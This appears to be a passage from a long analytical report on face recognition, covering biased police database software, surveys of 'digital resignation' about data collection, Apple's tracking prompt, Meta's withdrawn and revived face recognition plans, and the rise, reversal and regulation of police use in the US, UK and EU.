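Better software helps only if the police install it. Officers were still using a 2020 version to search the Police National Database for matches to a suspect's photograph after a crime. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the manufacturer had updated the software several times since.

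The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested that older version. At a threshold of 0.8 (on a different scale from Corsight's), the software found the right person in 99 per cent of searches where that person was in the database. When the person was not in the database, it wrongly returned a match in 0.04 per cent of searches for white subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, including 9.9 per cent for Black women. A threshold of 0.9 removed the false matches, but the software then found only 87 per cent of the Black subjects who were in the database. A false match in this kind of search puts an innocent person on a list of possible suspects, which officers then check.

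The database test contradicts Ritchie and Gray's statement that the systems now in use in the UK no longer have the old problem with non-white faces.

The response partly fits the learning view. The Home Office commissioned the test, and its *Summary* (2025) describes a separate test of the algorithm it intended for a new national service. But forces had been using the biased software for years, and the data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late November 2025. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police. If the regulator didn't know, the public's acceptance of database searches before then can hardly have been based on good information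 about them. POST reports that the technology was implicated in the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

### Objections that accuracy cannot answer

Some people object to face recognition because it makes mistakes, and others because it lets the police identify anyone who walks down a street. Better accuracy addresses the first objection but may strengthen the second, since a more accurate system is better at tracking people. Police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces with live cameras in 2024, and perfect accuracy would not have reduced that number. Police forces have also searched the passport database, which holds photographs that more than 45 million people supplied in order to travel. More accurate software would make those searches more effective, and so more troubling to people who think the police should not make them.

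A lower error rate doesn't determine who the remaining errors affect either, because that also depends on whom the police look for. In the database test, Black women made up 37 per cent of false top matches when the searches covered every group equally. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match police arrests, their share fell to 9 per cent.

In January 2026 the UK government announced plans to increase the number of live face recognition vans from ten to 50. If the vans scan five times as many faces, the error rate must fall by four-fifths to keep the number of false alerts the same. The announcement also came before a public consultation on safeguards had ended, and the legal framework followed only in November.

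### Telling learning from a moved reference point

If people are learning, their attitudes should follow news about how well the technology performs. Support should fall after a failure and recover once somebody fixes the fault. News of bias in police database searches should also lower support for those searches more than for unlocking a phone with a face. People who objected to errors should become more accepting as errors become rarer, while people who objected to being identified at all should not. If people's reference point has moved, their attitudes should instead depend on how common the technology has become and how long it has been around, and test results should make little difference. The months just after a launch are a poor time to distinguish between these explanations, because support often rises once a policy starts.

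Ritchie and Gray put the same questions to 1,107 people across the UK in 2020 and to 1,001 people in England and Wales in January 2026. The share who were comfortable with police using face recognition to search for people on watchlists barely changed, from 79 to almost 80 per cent, but trust in the police to use it responsibly fell from 63 to about 55 per cent.

Comfort therefore didn't rise as the software improved and police use spread, which counts a little against both learning and a moving reference point. But it was already high in 2020, so it had little room to grow. Only about 10 per cent of people in the 2026 survey felt they knew a lot about how and when police use the technology, so most had little news or experience to react to. The fall in trust looks more like learning from failure, especially as the second survey came a month after the bias report. But two surveys six years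 apart can't show which event caused the fall, or whether face recognition had anything to do with it.

The original refusals could provide better evidence of whether learning explains later acceptance. If a council bans live face recognition until false alerts fall below a stated rate for every ethnic group, anyone can check whether a system it later buys meets that standard. If the council buys one without checking its false-alert rate, learning is a poor explanation for the change of mind.

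## The case that people have given up rather than agreed

People may stop complaining about a technology without liking it any better, because complaining takes effort and achieves nothing. A shopper who turns down a loyalty card pays more for groceries, and the supermarket still tracks everyone else. A commuter who dislikes face recognition can take a longer route to the station, but the cameras stay up.

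Suppose a person dislikes a practice by an amount *d*, thinks that objecting has a probability *p* of getting rid of it, and would bear a cost *c* by objecting. It is worth objecting only if

*p* × *d* > *c*

With *d* = 10 and *c* = 1, the person speaks up if the chance of success is better than one in ten. If they come to think it is one in a hundred, they go quiet, and they would stay quiet even if their dislike doubled, so their silence is very weak evidence about *d*.

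### Digital resignation

In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* (2019), Draper and Turow use the term "digital resignation" for the condition that arises when people want to control the information companies have about them but feel unable to. They consider it a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

Privacy settings can have this effect. In the Policy & Internet interview *We aren't “rational actors” when it comes to privacy*, Draper gives the example of a photograph on a social network. The person who posts it can choose which friends see it, but has little say over what the company does with the data attached to it or the record of who liked it. Draper calls this an "illusion of control". The illusion also makes any unwanted exposure look like the user's own mistake, and people who blame themselves have less reason to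 organise. Draper leaves open whether companies do this deliberately.

People may also have given up on privacy policies rather than agreed to them. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) cites an estimate that reading every policy one meets online would take 25 days a year. The name "privacy policy" also misleads people. In the paper's survey, 65 per cent did not know that a site with such a policy may still share their information without permission.

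### What the surveys measured

That survey tested a claim common in marketing, that people knowingly trade their data for discounts. Interviewers telephoned 1,506 adult internet users in the United States and described three such trades. Only 4 per cent accepted all three. The interviewers also read out two statements, mixed in with others so that nobody would connect them. One was "I want to have control over what marketers can learn about me online", and the other was that the person had come to accept having little such control. Turow and colleagues classed the 58 per cent who agreed with both as resigned.

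People then had to say whether they would let their usual supermarket record all their purchases in return for discounts, and 43 per cent said yes. Only 33 per cent still agreed if the supermarket would work out whether they tended to buy low-fat food, and 19 per cent if it would infer their race or ethnic background.

Of those who took the basic offer, 57 per cent were resigned and only 32 per cent believed in such trades, even on a generous definition. Turow and colleagues conclude that people who give up their data are more likely to do so out of resignation than after weighing costs and benefits. But 58 per cent of the whole sample was resigned, so resignation was no more common among the takers. Believers in the trade were 21 per cent of the sample and 32 per cent of the takers, so approval helped predict who would accept the discount, while resignation did not. The figures still show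 that about two-thirds of the people who took the deal did not accept such trades in general.

The survey also found more resignation among people who knew more about marketing practices. This finding is hard to reconcile with the privacy panic cycle, in which people relax as they learn about a technology.

In 2022, Turow, Lelkes and colleagues used an unrestricted grant from Facebook to ask 2,014 adults similar questions for *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (2023).

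| | 2015 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Want control over what marketers learn | 84% | 91% |
| Have come to accept (2015) or believe (2022) that they have little control | 65% | 79% |
| Agree with both, so count as resigned | 58% | 74% |
| Would take the supermarket discount | 43% | 47% |
| Resigned, among those who would take it | 57% | 81% |
| Reject secret data collection in return for a discount | 91% | 88% |
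| Reject it strongly | 77% | 64% |

The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* treats the change from 58 to 74 per cent as a large rise in resignation. Some of that rise may come from the new wording. A campaigner angry about tracking could "believe" that people have little control over it but would be less likely to "accept" it. The first survey also used only the telephone, while most people answered the second online.

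Resignation looks more strongly linked to behaviour in 2022. Based on a calculation from the published percentages, about 51 per cent of resigned people would take the discount, compared with 34 per cent of the rest.

If people have given up without changing their minds, they should still express dislike when asked directly, and they did. Nearly nine in ten rejected secret collection in both years, and 79 per cent in 2022 called it urgent for Congress to regulate how companies use personal data. A moving reference point could explain the 13-point fall in the share who *strongly* rejected secret collection, but so could the switch from telephone to web, since people tend to choose extreme answers more often when an interviewer reads out the options. Neither explains why the share who strongly want control barely changed, from 61 to 60 per cent.

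Resignation is also less complete than the headline figure suggests. In 2022 only 46 per cent agreed that trying to protect their data makes no difference. A study of German internet users by Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, summarised in Grant's *Data Capitalism and the User* (2021), also found that people do not think protecting their privacy is entirely futile. *Towards democratic data agency* (2025) described participants from underserved groups who felt they could do little to prevent data extraction, while older participants were more concerned and more likely to take protective measures. It did not repeat the two-statement measure, so it can't show whether resignation has grown since 2022.

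### Opposition that people keep to themselves

Resigned people in these surveys told the researchers what they thought, but people may hide such views in public. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification. People misstate what they want because they expect trouble for saying it, or because they see no use in being the only one to say it. One of Kuran's main cases was Eastern Europe, where communist governments that had looked secure fell within months in 1989.

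An example adapted from Kuran shows how opposition can surface so suddenly. Ten residents all dislike a camera scheme. The first will object alone. The second and third will each join once two people have objected, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, who needs eight. The tenth will never speak. At first, only one person objects. Now suppose the second resident becomes slightly bolder and needs only one companion. That makes two objectors, which is enough for the third to join, then the fourth, and so on, so a small change in one person raises open opposition from one resident to nine.

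A technology that was refused and then quietly returned might therefore be less secure than it looks. The trouble with the theory is that almost any silence could conceal opposition, and nobody can see the thresholds beforehand. Large majorities openly tell pollsters they dislike commercial data collection, so a sense of futility explains their silence better than fear does. Preference falsification is more plausible where objecting carries a personal risk, as it might for an employee whose manager has just installed monitoring software.

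Kuran also thought that silence could eventually change what people privately believe, because newcomers never hear objections that nobody voices. Turow and colleagues similarly expect people a generation from now to take for granted that giving up personal information is how one gets along, which would make the current generation's resignation the next generation's baseline.

### Organisations that already hold the data

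A capability can also return even if public opinion hasn't changed, because the organisation that wants it already has most of what it needs. Koops links function creep to ratchet effects, where an expansion is hard to reverse, and to policy spillovers, where a measure adopted in one field spreads to another. Innovation also gives systems new functions, but function creep looks like one more step in the same direction, so it escapes the discussion it needs.

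An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that this makes function creep sound like an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so people should expect function creep wherever somebody holds data. Singapore's contact-tracing records are an example, since police access to them didn't depend on what the public had come to see as normal.

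An organisation that holds the data can also wait for a good moment. This goes beyond Koops's definition, which doesn't require anyone to plan the change. But an internal Meta memo about when to launch face recognition, covered in the next section, suggests that at least one company has thought about it. Public ignorance makes waiting easier. In the 2022 survey, only 30 per cent of Americans knew that some large cities had banned the police from using face recognition, and people who never heard of a ban are unlikely to notice when it ends.

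### Apple's tracking prompt as a test

If people have come to see tracking as normal, most should leave it on when offered an easy way to refuse. If they dislike it but saw no way out, they should refuse quickly. Apple began a rough test of this on 26 April 2021, when it required iPhone apps to ask before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies link one phone's activity across different apps. Until then, apps could read it by default. Owners could block this in their settings, and Rosenfelder's *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement* puts the share who had at 25 to 30 per cent. In terms of the inequality, the new rule cut *c* to a single tap and raised *p* close to 1.

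People in the advertising business soon disagreed about how many users had opted in. Bauer's *ATT Opt-In Rates* sorted the competing figures by what each counted. Bauer worked for Branch and Rosenfelder worked for AppsFlyer. Both companies sell advertising measurement.

| What the figure counts | Share allowing tracking | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All active users across all apps, 2021 | 4–13% | Bauer |
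| Advertisements shown with the identifier available, 2021 | 15–30% | Bauer |
| People who saw the prompt, 2021 | About 37% | Bauer |
| People who saw the prompt, later estimate | 40% | Rosenfelder |
| The same, plus people whose phones never show it | 30% | Rosenfelder |

The lowest figure overstates refusal because it counts anyone who has blocked all tracking requests on their phone as refusing in every app they open, including apps that would never have asked. Many apps don't ask. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) found that only 24.7 per cent of the apps it studied declared the permission they would need to do so. The 37 and 40 per cent figures understate refusal because they leave out people who refused in advance.

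The 30 per cent figure is the best of these for judging consent, although it includes some people, such as children, whose phones don't let them choose. By AppsFlyer's numbers, tracking was available on 70 to 75 per cent of phones before the change and about 30 per cent afterwards. Few people can have changed their minds about tracking in the weeks after an update, so for many, leaving it switched on had not meant agreeing to it.

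Users lost little by refusing to be tracked. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) compared Apple's store with Google's over eighteen months around the framework's introduction. Fewer new apps appeared on Apple's store at first, but numbers recovered within weeks, and the effects on updates and ratings were very small.

Because refusing took so little effort (*c* was near zero), even a faint dislike was enough, so the result shows which way people leaned but not how strongly they felt. Cheyre and colleagues describe the change as a move from opt-out to opt-in. People often stick with defaults, though anyone who saw this prompt had to tap an answer. A defender of the moving reference point could also argue that the word "track" in the prompt revived an old objection in people who had stopped thinking about it.

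Acceptance may also have grown since. Adjust, another measurement company, recorded opt-in rates of 16 per cent in May 2021 and 25 per cent in 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. Adjust's *Mobile App Use Grew Globally In 2025 With Continued Move To Multi-Platform* (2026) gives 35 per cent for early 2025 and 38 per cent for early 2026. IT Brief UK reported higher national averages in 2025, of 47 per cent in Germany and just under 51 per cent in France.

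Adjust's recent figures cover only users who let apps ask to track them, so the opt-in rate can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 16 people in 100 allow tracking and 12 of the others block all requests, the rate becomes 16 out of 88, or 18 per cent. To reach 38 per cent this way, 58 would have to block all requests, and Rosenfelder estimates that only 10 to 12 per cent of users have. The rise must have other causes, such as users growing more willing, apps asking at better moments, or a change in how Adjust counts.

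AppsFlyer's opt-in rate among people who saw the prompt rose only from about 37 to 40 per cent. The two companies report similar rates now but different starting rates. If AppsFlyer is right, people's preferences have hardly changed, as we would expect if they were resigned to tracking. But if Adjust is right, willingness to accept tracking has more than doubled in five years, and resignation alone can't explain that unless people have also begun to doubt that refusing works.

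They may have grounds for doubt. Cheyre and colleagues note that companies may have replaced the identifier with other methods, such as inferring which phone is which or tracking people within their own services, so some people who refused could still have been tracked.

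## Face recognition: what was refused and what came back

Companies, courts and legislatures have refused face recognition many times since 2011. Consumer products and policing have separate histories, and some refusals have held in both.

### Google's refusal and Facebook's photo tags

In May 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's executive chairman, told a technology conference that Google had built software that identified people by their faces and had withheld it. He worried about what would happen if someone combined face recognition with mobile phone tracking. As far as he knew, it was the only technology Google had built and then decided to stop.

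Google had refused to let people identify strangers by their faces, but it kept using face recognition for more limited purposes. From 2015, Google Photos grouped users' pictures by face, and users supplied the names. In 2018, a doorbell from Nest, Google's smart-home brand, began announcing visitors it recognised. Other companies sold the product that Schmidt had described. Clearview AI offered it to police, and the website PimEyes lets anyone upload a picture of a face and find more pictures of the same person. As far as is publicly known, Google has not released a general tool for naming strangers in the fifteen years since its refusal.

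Facebook made the opposite choice and, from late 2010, suggested names for people in photographs its users uploaded. It switched the feature on by default. The software turned each face into a template or "faceprint", a string of numbers describing the face, and compared it with the templates of the uploader's friends.

European regulators objected early. After an audit by Ireland's data protection commissioner, Facebook turned the feature off in the EU in 2012 and deleted the templates it held there. It brought face recognition back to Europe in 2018, but only for people who agreed to it. The capability had returned with a better safeguard, as the learning view would predict, although critics complained that the consent screens steered people toward saying yes.

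In the United States the pressure came from a lawsuit. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they collect a scan of someone's face, and it lets people sue for at least $1,000 per violation without proving any further harm. Hartzog and colleagues argue that a focus on harm keeps small intrusions out of court, and this law avoids that focus. Facebook users sued in 2015, and in February 2021 a federal judge approved a $650 million settlement. That November Facebook, newly renamed Meta, announced that it would shut down its face recognition system worldwide and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people.

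Meta gave "growing societal concerns" as its reason for the shutdown. EFF thinks Meta stopped only because of the legal and financial consequences. The settlement covered only users in Illinois, so it can't fully explain a worldwide shutdown, but Meta had good reason to expect more lawsuits. Texas later obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over the same feature.

The refusal was also narrower than the headlines suggested. Meta deleted the faceprints but kept the software that had made them. It said it was moving from broad identification to limited uses, such as helping people prove who they are. It did not rule out face recognition in later products.

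### A narrow return, and a plan for a wider one

Meta's first camera glasses went on sale in September 2021 without face recognition. The New York Times reported in 2026 that Meta had considered including it but dropped the idea because of technical problems and ethical concerns. This was a weaker refusal than Google's, because leaving a feature out for technical reasons only postpones it.

In October 2024, Meta brought face recognition back to Facebook and Instagram for a purpose that was hard to object to, catching scam advertisements that used stolen pictures of celebrities. It began comparing the faces in suspicious advertisements with the celebrities' own profile pictures, and said it would delete the face data after each comparison whether or not it found a match. It also tested face recognition as a way for people locked out of their accounts to get back in by recording a short video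 of themselves. When Meta extended the system to Britain and the EU in 2025, public figures there had to opt in.

Someone could have opposed photo tagging in 2021 and accepted this system in 2024 without changing their standards, because the new system covers far fewer people and protects the people it covers. It also fits what Meta said in 2021 about limited uses.

Meta was already planning to add face recognition to the glasses. In May 2025 an internal memo from its hardware division, Reality Labs, described launching the feature in a "dynamic political environment" in which civil society groups would have their resources "focused on other concerns", according to the *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), which 75 organisations signed. The New York Times reported that Meta had also considered offering the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind, but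 had not done so.

The memo is unusually direct evidence about how a company expected its critics to behave. Its writers assumed that these groups would attack the product if they had the time, and were waiting for *c*, the cost of objecting in the previous section's inequality, to rise. They were not counting on anyone having grown used to the idea or learned that it was safe.

Staff called the feature Name Tag. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) reports that engineers considered two versions. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms. The other would also identify strangers who had a public account on a service such as Instagram.

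The friends-only version would affect more people than photo tagging, though the two sound similar. The software has to measure every passer-by's face to find out which ones belong to friends. The coalition letter's signatories argue that there is no way to get meaningful consent from everyone affected. Someone across a train carriage, for example, never sees the terms of service that the wearer can agree to.

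### The code in the app

The New York Times published the memo's contents on 13 February 2026. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, wrote to federal and state regulators the same day and asked them to block the plan. In March three senators asked Meta about stalking, opt-outs and whether it would share face data with law enforcement, in questions published by the Office of Senator Markey. They also pointed out that Meta had abandoned face recognition on Facebook, Computer Weekly reported. The coalition letter followed in April and called the plan "a red line society must not cross". By May the Texas attorney general had opened an investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns*.

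The senators and the 75 organisations both used the 2021 shutdown as their reference point. A public refusal like this can therefore give later critics a fixed point of comparison for a new product, at least if they follow the subject professionally.

On 4 June 2026, WIRED reported that parts of the system were already on people's phones, in the code of Meta AI, the app that connects the glasses to a phone. *Meta's smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize* (Horne, 2026) noted that Meta had added core components as early as January but had not switched them on. The app had more than 50 million downloads.

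Engadget's *Meta quietly removes face-recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that the code would have turned pictures of faces into biometric identifiers, stored them on the phone and checked each new face against them. EFF confirmed this by examining the code, which included a trigger for "Person recognized" alerts. *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the system also kept faces it did not recognise. Storing the data on the phone is a safeguard, as it is with Apple's Face ID, but this system would have stored the faces of passers-by as well as the owner's.

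Meta removed the code in an update on 5 June and denied that the timing was related to WIRED's report. Its communications chief, Andy Stone, called the feature a pilot and said Meta had made no "final decision on what to do here, if anything". EFF noted that Meta would not tell WIRED whether it planned to bring the system back.

| Date | Step | Change in scope | Change in safeguards | Who decided |
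|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | Facebook suggests names in photographs | Faces in uploaded pictures | On by default | Facebook |
| May 2011 | Google reveals that it has withheld a face identification tool | No release | None | Google |
| 2012 | Facebook stops suggesting names in the EU | Ends there | Templates deleted | Facebook, after a regulator's audit |
| 2018 | Face recognition returns in the EU | Much as before | Users must opt in | Facebook |
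| November 2021 | Facebook's system closes worldwide | Ends photo tagging | Over a billion faceprints deleted | Meta, after a $650 million settlement |
| October 2024 | Checks for scam advertisements and locked accounts | Far narrower than tagging | Face data deleted after each check | Meta |
| January 2026 | Dormant NameTag code enters the app | Potentially everyone a wearer looks at | Data kept on the phone; no consent from passers-by | Meta, without an announcement |
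| June 2026 | NameTag code removed | Back to the 2024 uses | No promise about the future | Meta, a day after WIRED's report |

### After the withdrawal

Meta did not abandon the idea. After WIRED reported that the company had held talks with Rank One, a face recognition developer whose board includes a former deputy director of the CIA, Meta again denied in mid-June that it had concrete plans. *Meta continues to deflect concerns about facial recognition features* (Hutchinson, 2026) described that denial as one of several. In July, Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed in an interview that the company was exploring face identification for visually impaired people.

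Bosworth said the request Meta gets most often from blind users is to be told who is in the room with them. Veterans with brain injuries ask for something similar because they struggle to remember people they have met. *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bosworth as saying they are "not asking for a global central database of faces", only for the people they know. Meta could meet much of that need with an opt-in feature loaded with the faces of friends who have agreed. The feature would still have to scan strangers to find those friends, but it could discard the strangers' faces immediately, whereas the June code kept them.

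A feature limited in this way would plausibly count as a "nick" in Hartzog and colleagues' sense, and a later update could widen it. Volokh's example of the town that already owns street cameras applies almost exactly, because adding face recognition to glasses people already own would take only a software update. Meta and its partner EssilorLuxottica reportedly sold more than seven million pairs in 2025.

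In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Smart glasses privacy reckoning* that Meta was also testing "super-sensing" glasses with cameras that are always on. The company was making the recording light harder to disable, after people had modified their glasses to film others without it. That month, New York banned smart glasses from all 1,240 of its courts.

As far as public reporting shows, Meta had not launched NameTag by early December 2026, and objections had grown. *Norway Considers Ban On Meta Glasses' New Facial Recognition Features* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Norway was considering restrictions on the glasses because of face recognition. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain called for a common EU position. It also describes a ruling due by 24 December on whether Meta must stop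 selling the glasses in the Netherlands, and a warning from the Dutch data protection authority against buying AI camera glasses for general use. In October the optician Hans Anders withdrew the Ray-Ban models from its shops in the Netherlands and Belgium. Most of these disputes are about covert filming, with face recognition as one of several fears.

Meta introduced two styles without cameras in September. Techsponential's *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) points out that Meta began work on them well before the backlash and seems to have wanted lighter, cheaper glasses, so they may not be a concession, even though they look like one. Sales of the camera models rose during the same period.

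Ambrose (2026), in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses*, treats the objections as another instance of the panic cycle that her think tank, ITIF, has described before. She wants governments to punish misuse under existing laws and to pass a general federal privacy law, with no special rules for glasses. Her approach would cover the method two Harvard students demonstrated in 2024, when they identified strangers on the Boston subway by connecting ordinary Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a commercial face search. A ban on NameTag would not have stopped them. The weakness of her approach is that people rarely complain about something they haven't noticed. In a German survey by the campaign group HateAid, which Soares cites, 61 per cent of adults did not recognise the glasses' light as a sign that they were recording.

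### American bans and what became of them

San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted in May 2019 to stop city departments, including the police, from using face recognition. It was the first large American city to do so. Oakland, Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed, and Portland also barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public. Within months, San Francisco had to amend its rule because it had accidentally outlawed the city's own iPhones, which came with Face ID. The amendment made an exception for this mild form of face recognition, which was already in everyday use, but the ban still applied to the police.

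The companies acted a year later, during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. In one week of June 2020, IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law to govern it.

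Microsoft has kept most closely to its refusal, and in 2024 extended it by barring American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for face recognition. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, but in January 2024 a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. Amazon denied breaking its pledge, which had been about police departments and criminal investigations. In 2023 IBM signed a contract with the British government for a biometric matching system that was to include faces, and said this was not general-purpose face recognition.

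Neither IBM nor Amazon openly withdrew its refusal, but each had worded it in a way that allowed some later sales. The refusals also did little to keep the technology from police, since Clearview, NEC and other specialist suppliers had made no such promise.

Governments reversed themselves more openly. From July 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval before using face recognition, which amounted to a ban. A year later, it replaced that rule with a law that allowed police to use face recognition for listed purposes. The new law set a minimum accuracy score in federal tests and prohibited live tracking and arrests based on a match alone. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020 and lifted the ban for investigations of violent crime in July 2022, as murders rose. California let a three-year moratorium on face recognition in police body cameras expire at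 the start of 2023.

A moving reference point is a poor explanation for these reversals, because they came quickly and nearly everyone who had voted for the bans could remember doing so. Virginia's law fits the learning view fairly well, because the legislature allowed a narrower use with conditions. New Orleans is harder to place under any of the three explanations. Its council seems to have wanted the technology more because crime had got worse, and people can change their minds for that reason without forgetting, learning anything new about the software or giving up.

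The next expansion in New Orleans came without a public decision. In 2025 the Washington Post reported that police there had received live alerts for about two years from a private network of face recognition cameras, although the 2022 rule allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief paused the alerts once they attracted attention. The Post had also found in 2024 that San Francisco officers asked neighbouring forces to run face searches that their own city forbade. Residents had not been told about these practices, so they can hardly have accepted them.

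Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted face recognition between 2019 and 2021. Virginia and New Orleans are the well-known reversals, while San Francisco, Boston and Portland kept their bans through at least 2025. Nobody seems to have tracked all two dozen, so the failure rate is unknown, but a ban in force for six years is good evidence that refusals of this kind don't always weaken over time.

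### A British refusal with conditions

South Wales Police began using live face recognition in 2017, and the Metropolitan Police in London ran trials around the same time. Ed Bridges, who lived in Cardiff, believed the cameras had scanned him twice, once while shopping before Christmas and once at a peaceful protest. He sued, and in August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour.

The judges found three faults. Officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force's assessment of the effect on people's data was inadequate. The force had also failed to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court agreed with the police that scanning Bridges was a proportionate interference with his privacy. It objected to how the force had used the technology and left the force free to try again.

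The police did that. The College of Policing published national guidance in 2022, forces commissioned the accuracy tests described earlier, and South Wales resumed deployments. In a second case, Shaun Thompson, a community worker whom the cameras had wrongly flagged, and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the Metropolitan Police's policy still left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. The High Court dismissed their claim in 2026, six years after a similar objection had succeeded against the South Wales force's rules.

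Police use of face recognition grew greatly between the two rulings. Two forces had carried out nearly all the early deployments. Police made 4.6 million scans in 2024, before the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, announced ten vans for seven more forces in August 2025. Five months later the government was planning for 50 vans.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Metropolitan Police also tested fixed cameras, rather than cameras on vans, in Croydon, south London. The Home Office credits the pilot with 173 arrests and reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5 per cent from the year before. It gives no figure for a similar area without the cameras, so it is unclear how much of the fall the cameras caused.

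The kind of person on the watchlist also changed. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2026, police used face recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders, and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Many people will feel little sympathy for sex offenders, which makes this an easy step to take. But it is function creep, because cameras that had been used to find wanted people were now also used to check on people the police supervise.

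### The 2026 framework

All this happened without an act of Parliament written for face recognition. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that the technology has spread through police forces and private companies with no specific legislation. The government now agrees that a law is needed, and the Home Office consulted the public on one from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It said it would respond within 12 weeks but took almost 38. The Croydon pilot ended and the Carnival took place during that time.

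The response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), came on 4 November. It promises a law covering the police and other public bodies, with a new independent body to monitor them. In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published the same day, the Home Office said police would have to test the technology independently for bias. The regulator could ask a court for an injunction against a force that persistently broke the rules. Statutory codes of practice would cover the police and businesses such as shops.

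These are substantial additions to forces' current guidance, but the central limit on use looks weaker. Police use would have to be "intelligence led and proportionate", which the Home Office says means using the cameras only when officers believe that wanted people could be present in an area. That condition is met in the centre of a large city on almost any day. The rule also fits poorly with the Carnival operation that the Home Office praises in the same announcement, because registered sex offenders are not necessarily wanted for anything.

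William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, whose office the new body would probably absorb, had asked for more in his *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026), where he called for a meaningful regulatory regime that would put principles such as necessity into practice. On 17 November he replied to the government in the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He welcomed the plan but asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular use was acceptable, and whether the regulator would have enough money. He also expects face recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones, and wants Parliament to be able to add new technologies to the law as they appear.

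That forecast matters because scanning a street would cost much less. Software added to an existing camera doesn't need the crew and parking space that a van does, and few passers-by would notice the change, whereas they can see a van. A rule that seems strict enough for 50 vans may be very loose when applied to a national camera network.

Officials who support the framework have also chosen a reference point. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, called face recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching, and a former head of counter-terrorism policing placed it in the tradition of fingerprints and DNA. Compared with those techniques, it looks like the next modest improvement. But police normally take fingerprints from suspects or crime scenes, not from everyone who walks down the high street. The change is far larger when measured from 2015, when an officer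 could not identify people on the street just by pointing a camera at them.

### The European ban and its exceptions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. Police may still use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, and to act against a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of terrorism. They may also use it to look for suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

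Even then, a national law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each operation in advance. In an emergency, the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, asked the Home Office to copy this approach, with a short list of permitted purposes in law and independent authorisation.

The ban is looser than some EU institutions once wanted. In an early draft of a policy paper, leaked in January 2020, the European Commission considered banning face recognition in public places for three to five years, but it dropped the idea from the published version. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to prohibit live use without exceptions. National governments insisted on the exceptions, and negotiators restored them that December. The outcome was a compromise between institutions that had disagreed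 from the start, and it did not depend on the public growing used to the technology.

The Act's ban does not cover searches of recorded footage, though the Act regulates them as high-risk. Face recognition can still spread through these searches, because one run an hour after someone walks past can reveal nearly as much about where they went as a live search. British police already search recorded images far more widely than they use live cameras.

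| Date | Step | Change in scope | Change in safeguards | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | San Francisco bans city use | Ends police use by the city | A ban replaces discretion | City legislature |
| June 2020 | IBM, Amazon and Microsoft limit sales | Fewer suppliers for US police | Company pledges, each worded differently | The companies |
| August 2020 | Ruling against South Wales Police | Deployments halted for a time | Clearer limits and bias checks required | Court of Appeal |
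| July 2022 | Virginia and New Orleans permit some use | Searches in listed investigations | Conditions replace bans | State and city legislatures |
| February 2025 | EU ban on live police use takes effect | Three permitted purposes | Prior authorisation for each operation | EU institutions |
| August 2025 | Vans for seven more British forces | Wider geographical use | Existing guidance | Home Office |
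| October 2025 | Fixed cameras in Croydon | Vans no longer needed there | Existing guidance | Metropolitan Police |
| January 2026 | Plan for 50 British vans | Five times as many vans | Consultation still open | Government |
| 2026 | Challenge to London's policy fails | Use can continue | Court accepts the existing policy | High Court |
| November 2026 | British framework proposed | Also covers other public bodies | Regulator, testing and statutory codes promised | Government; Parliament has yet to vote |

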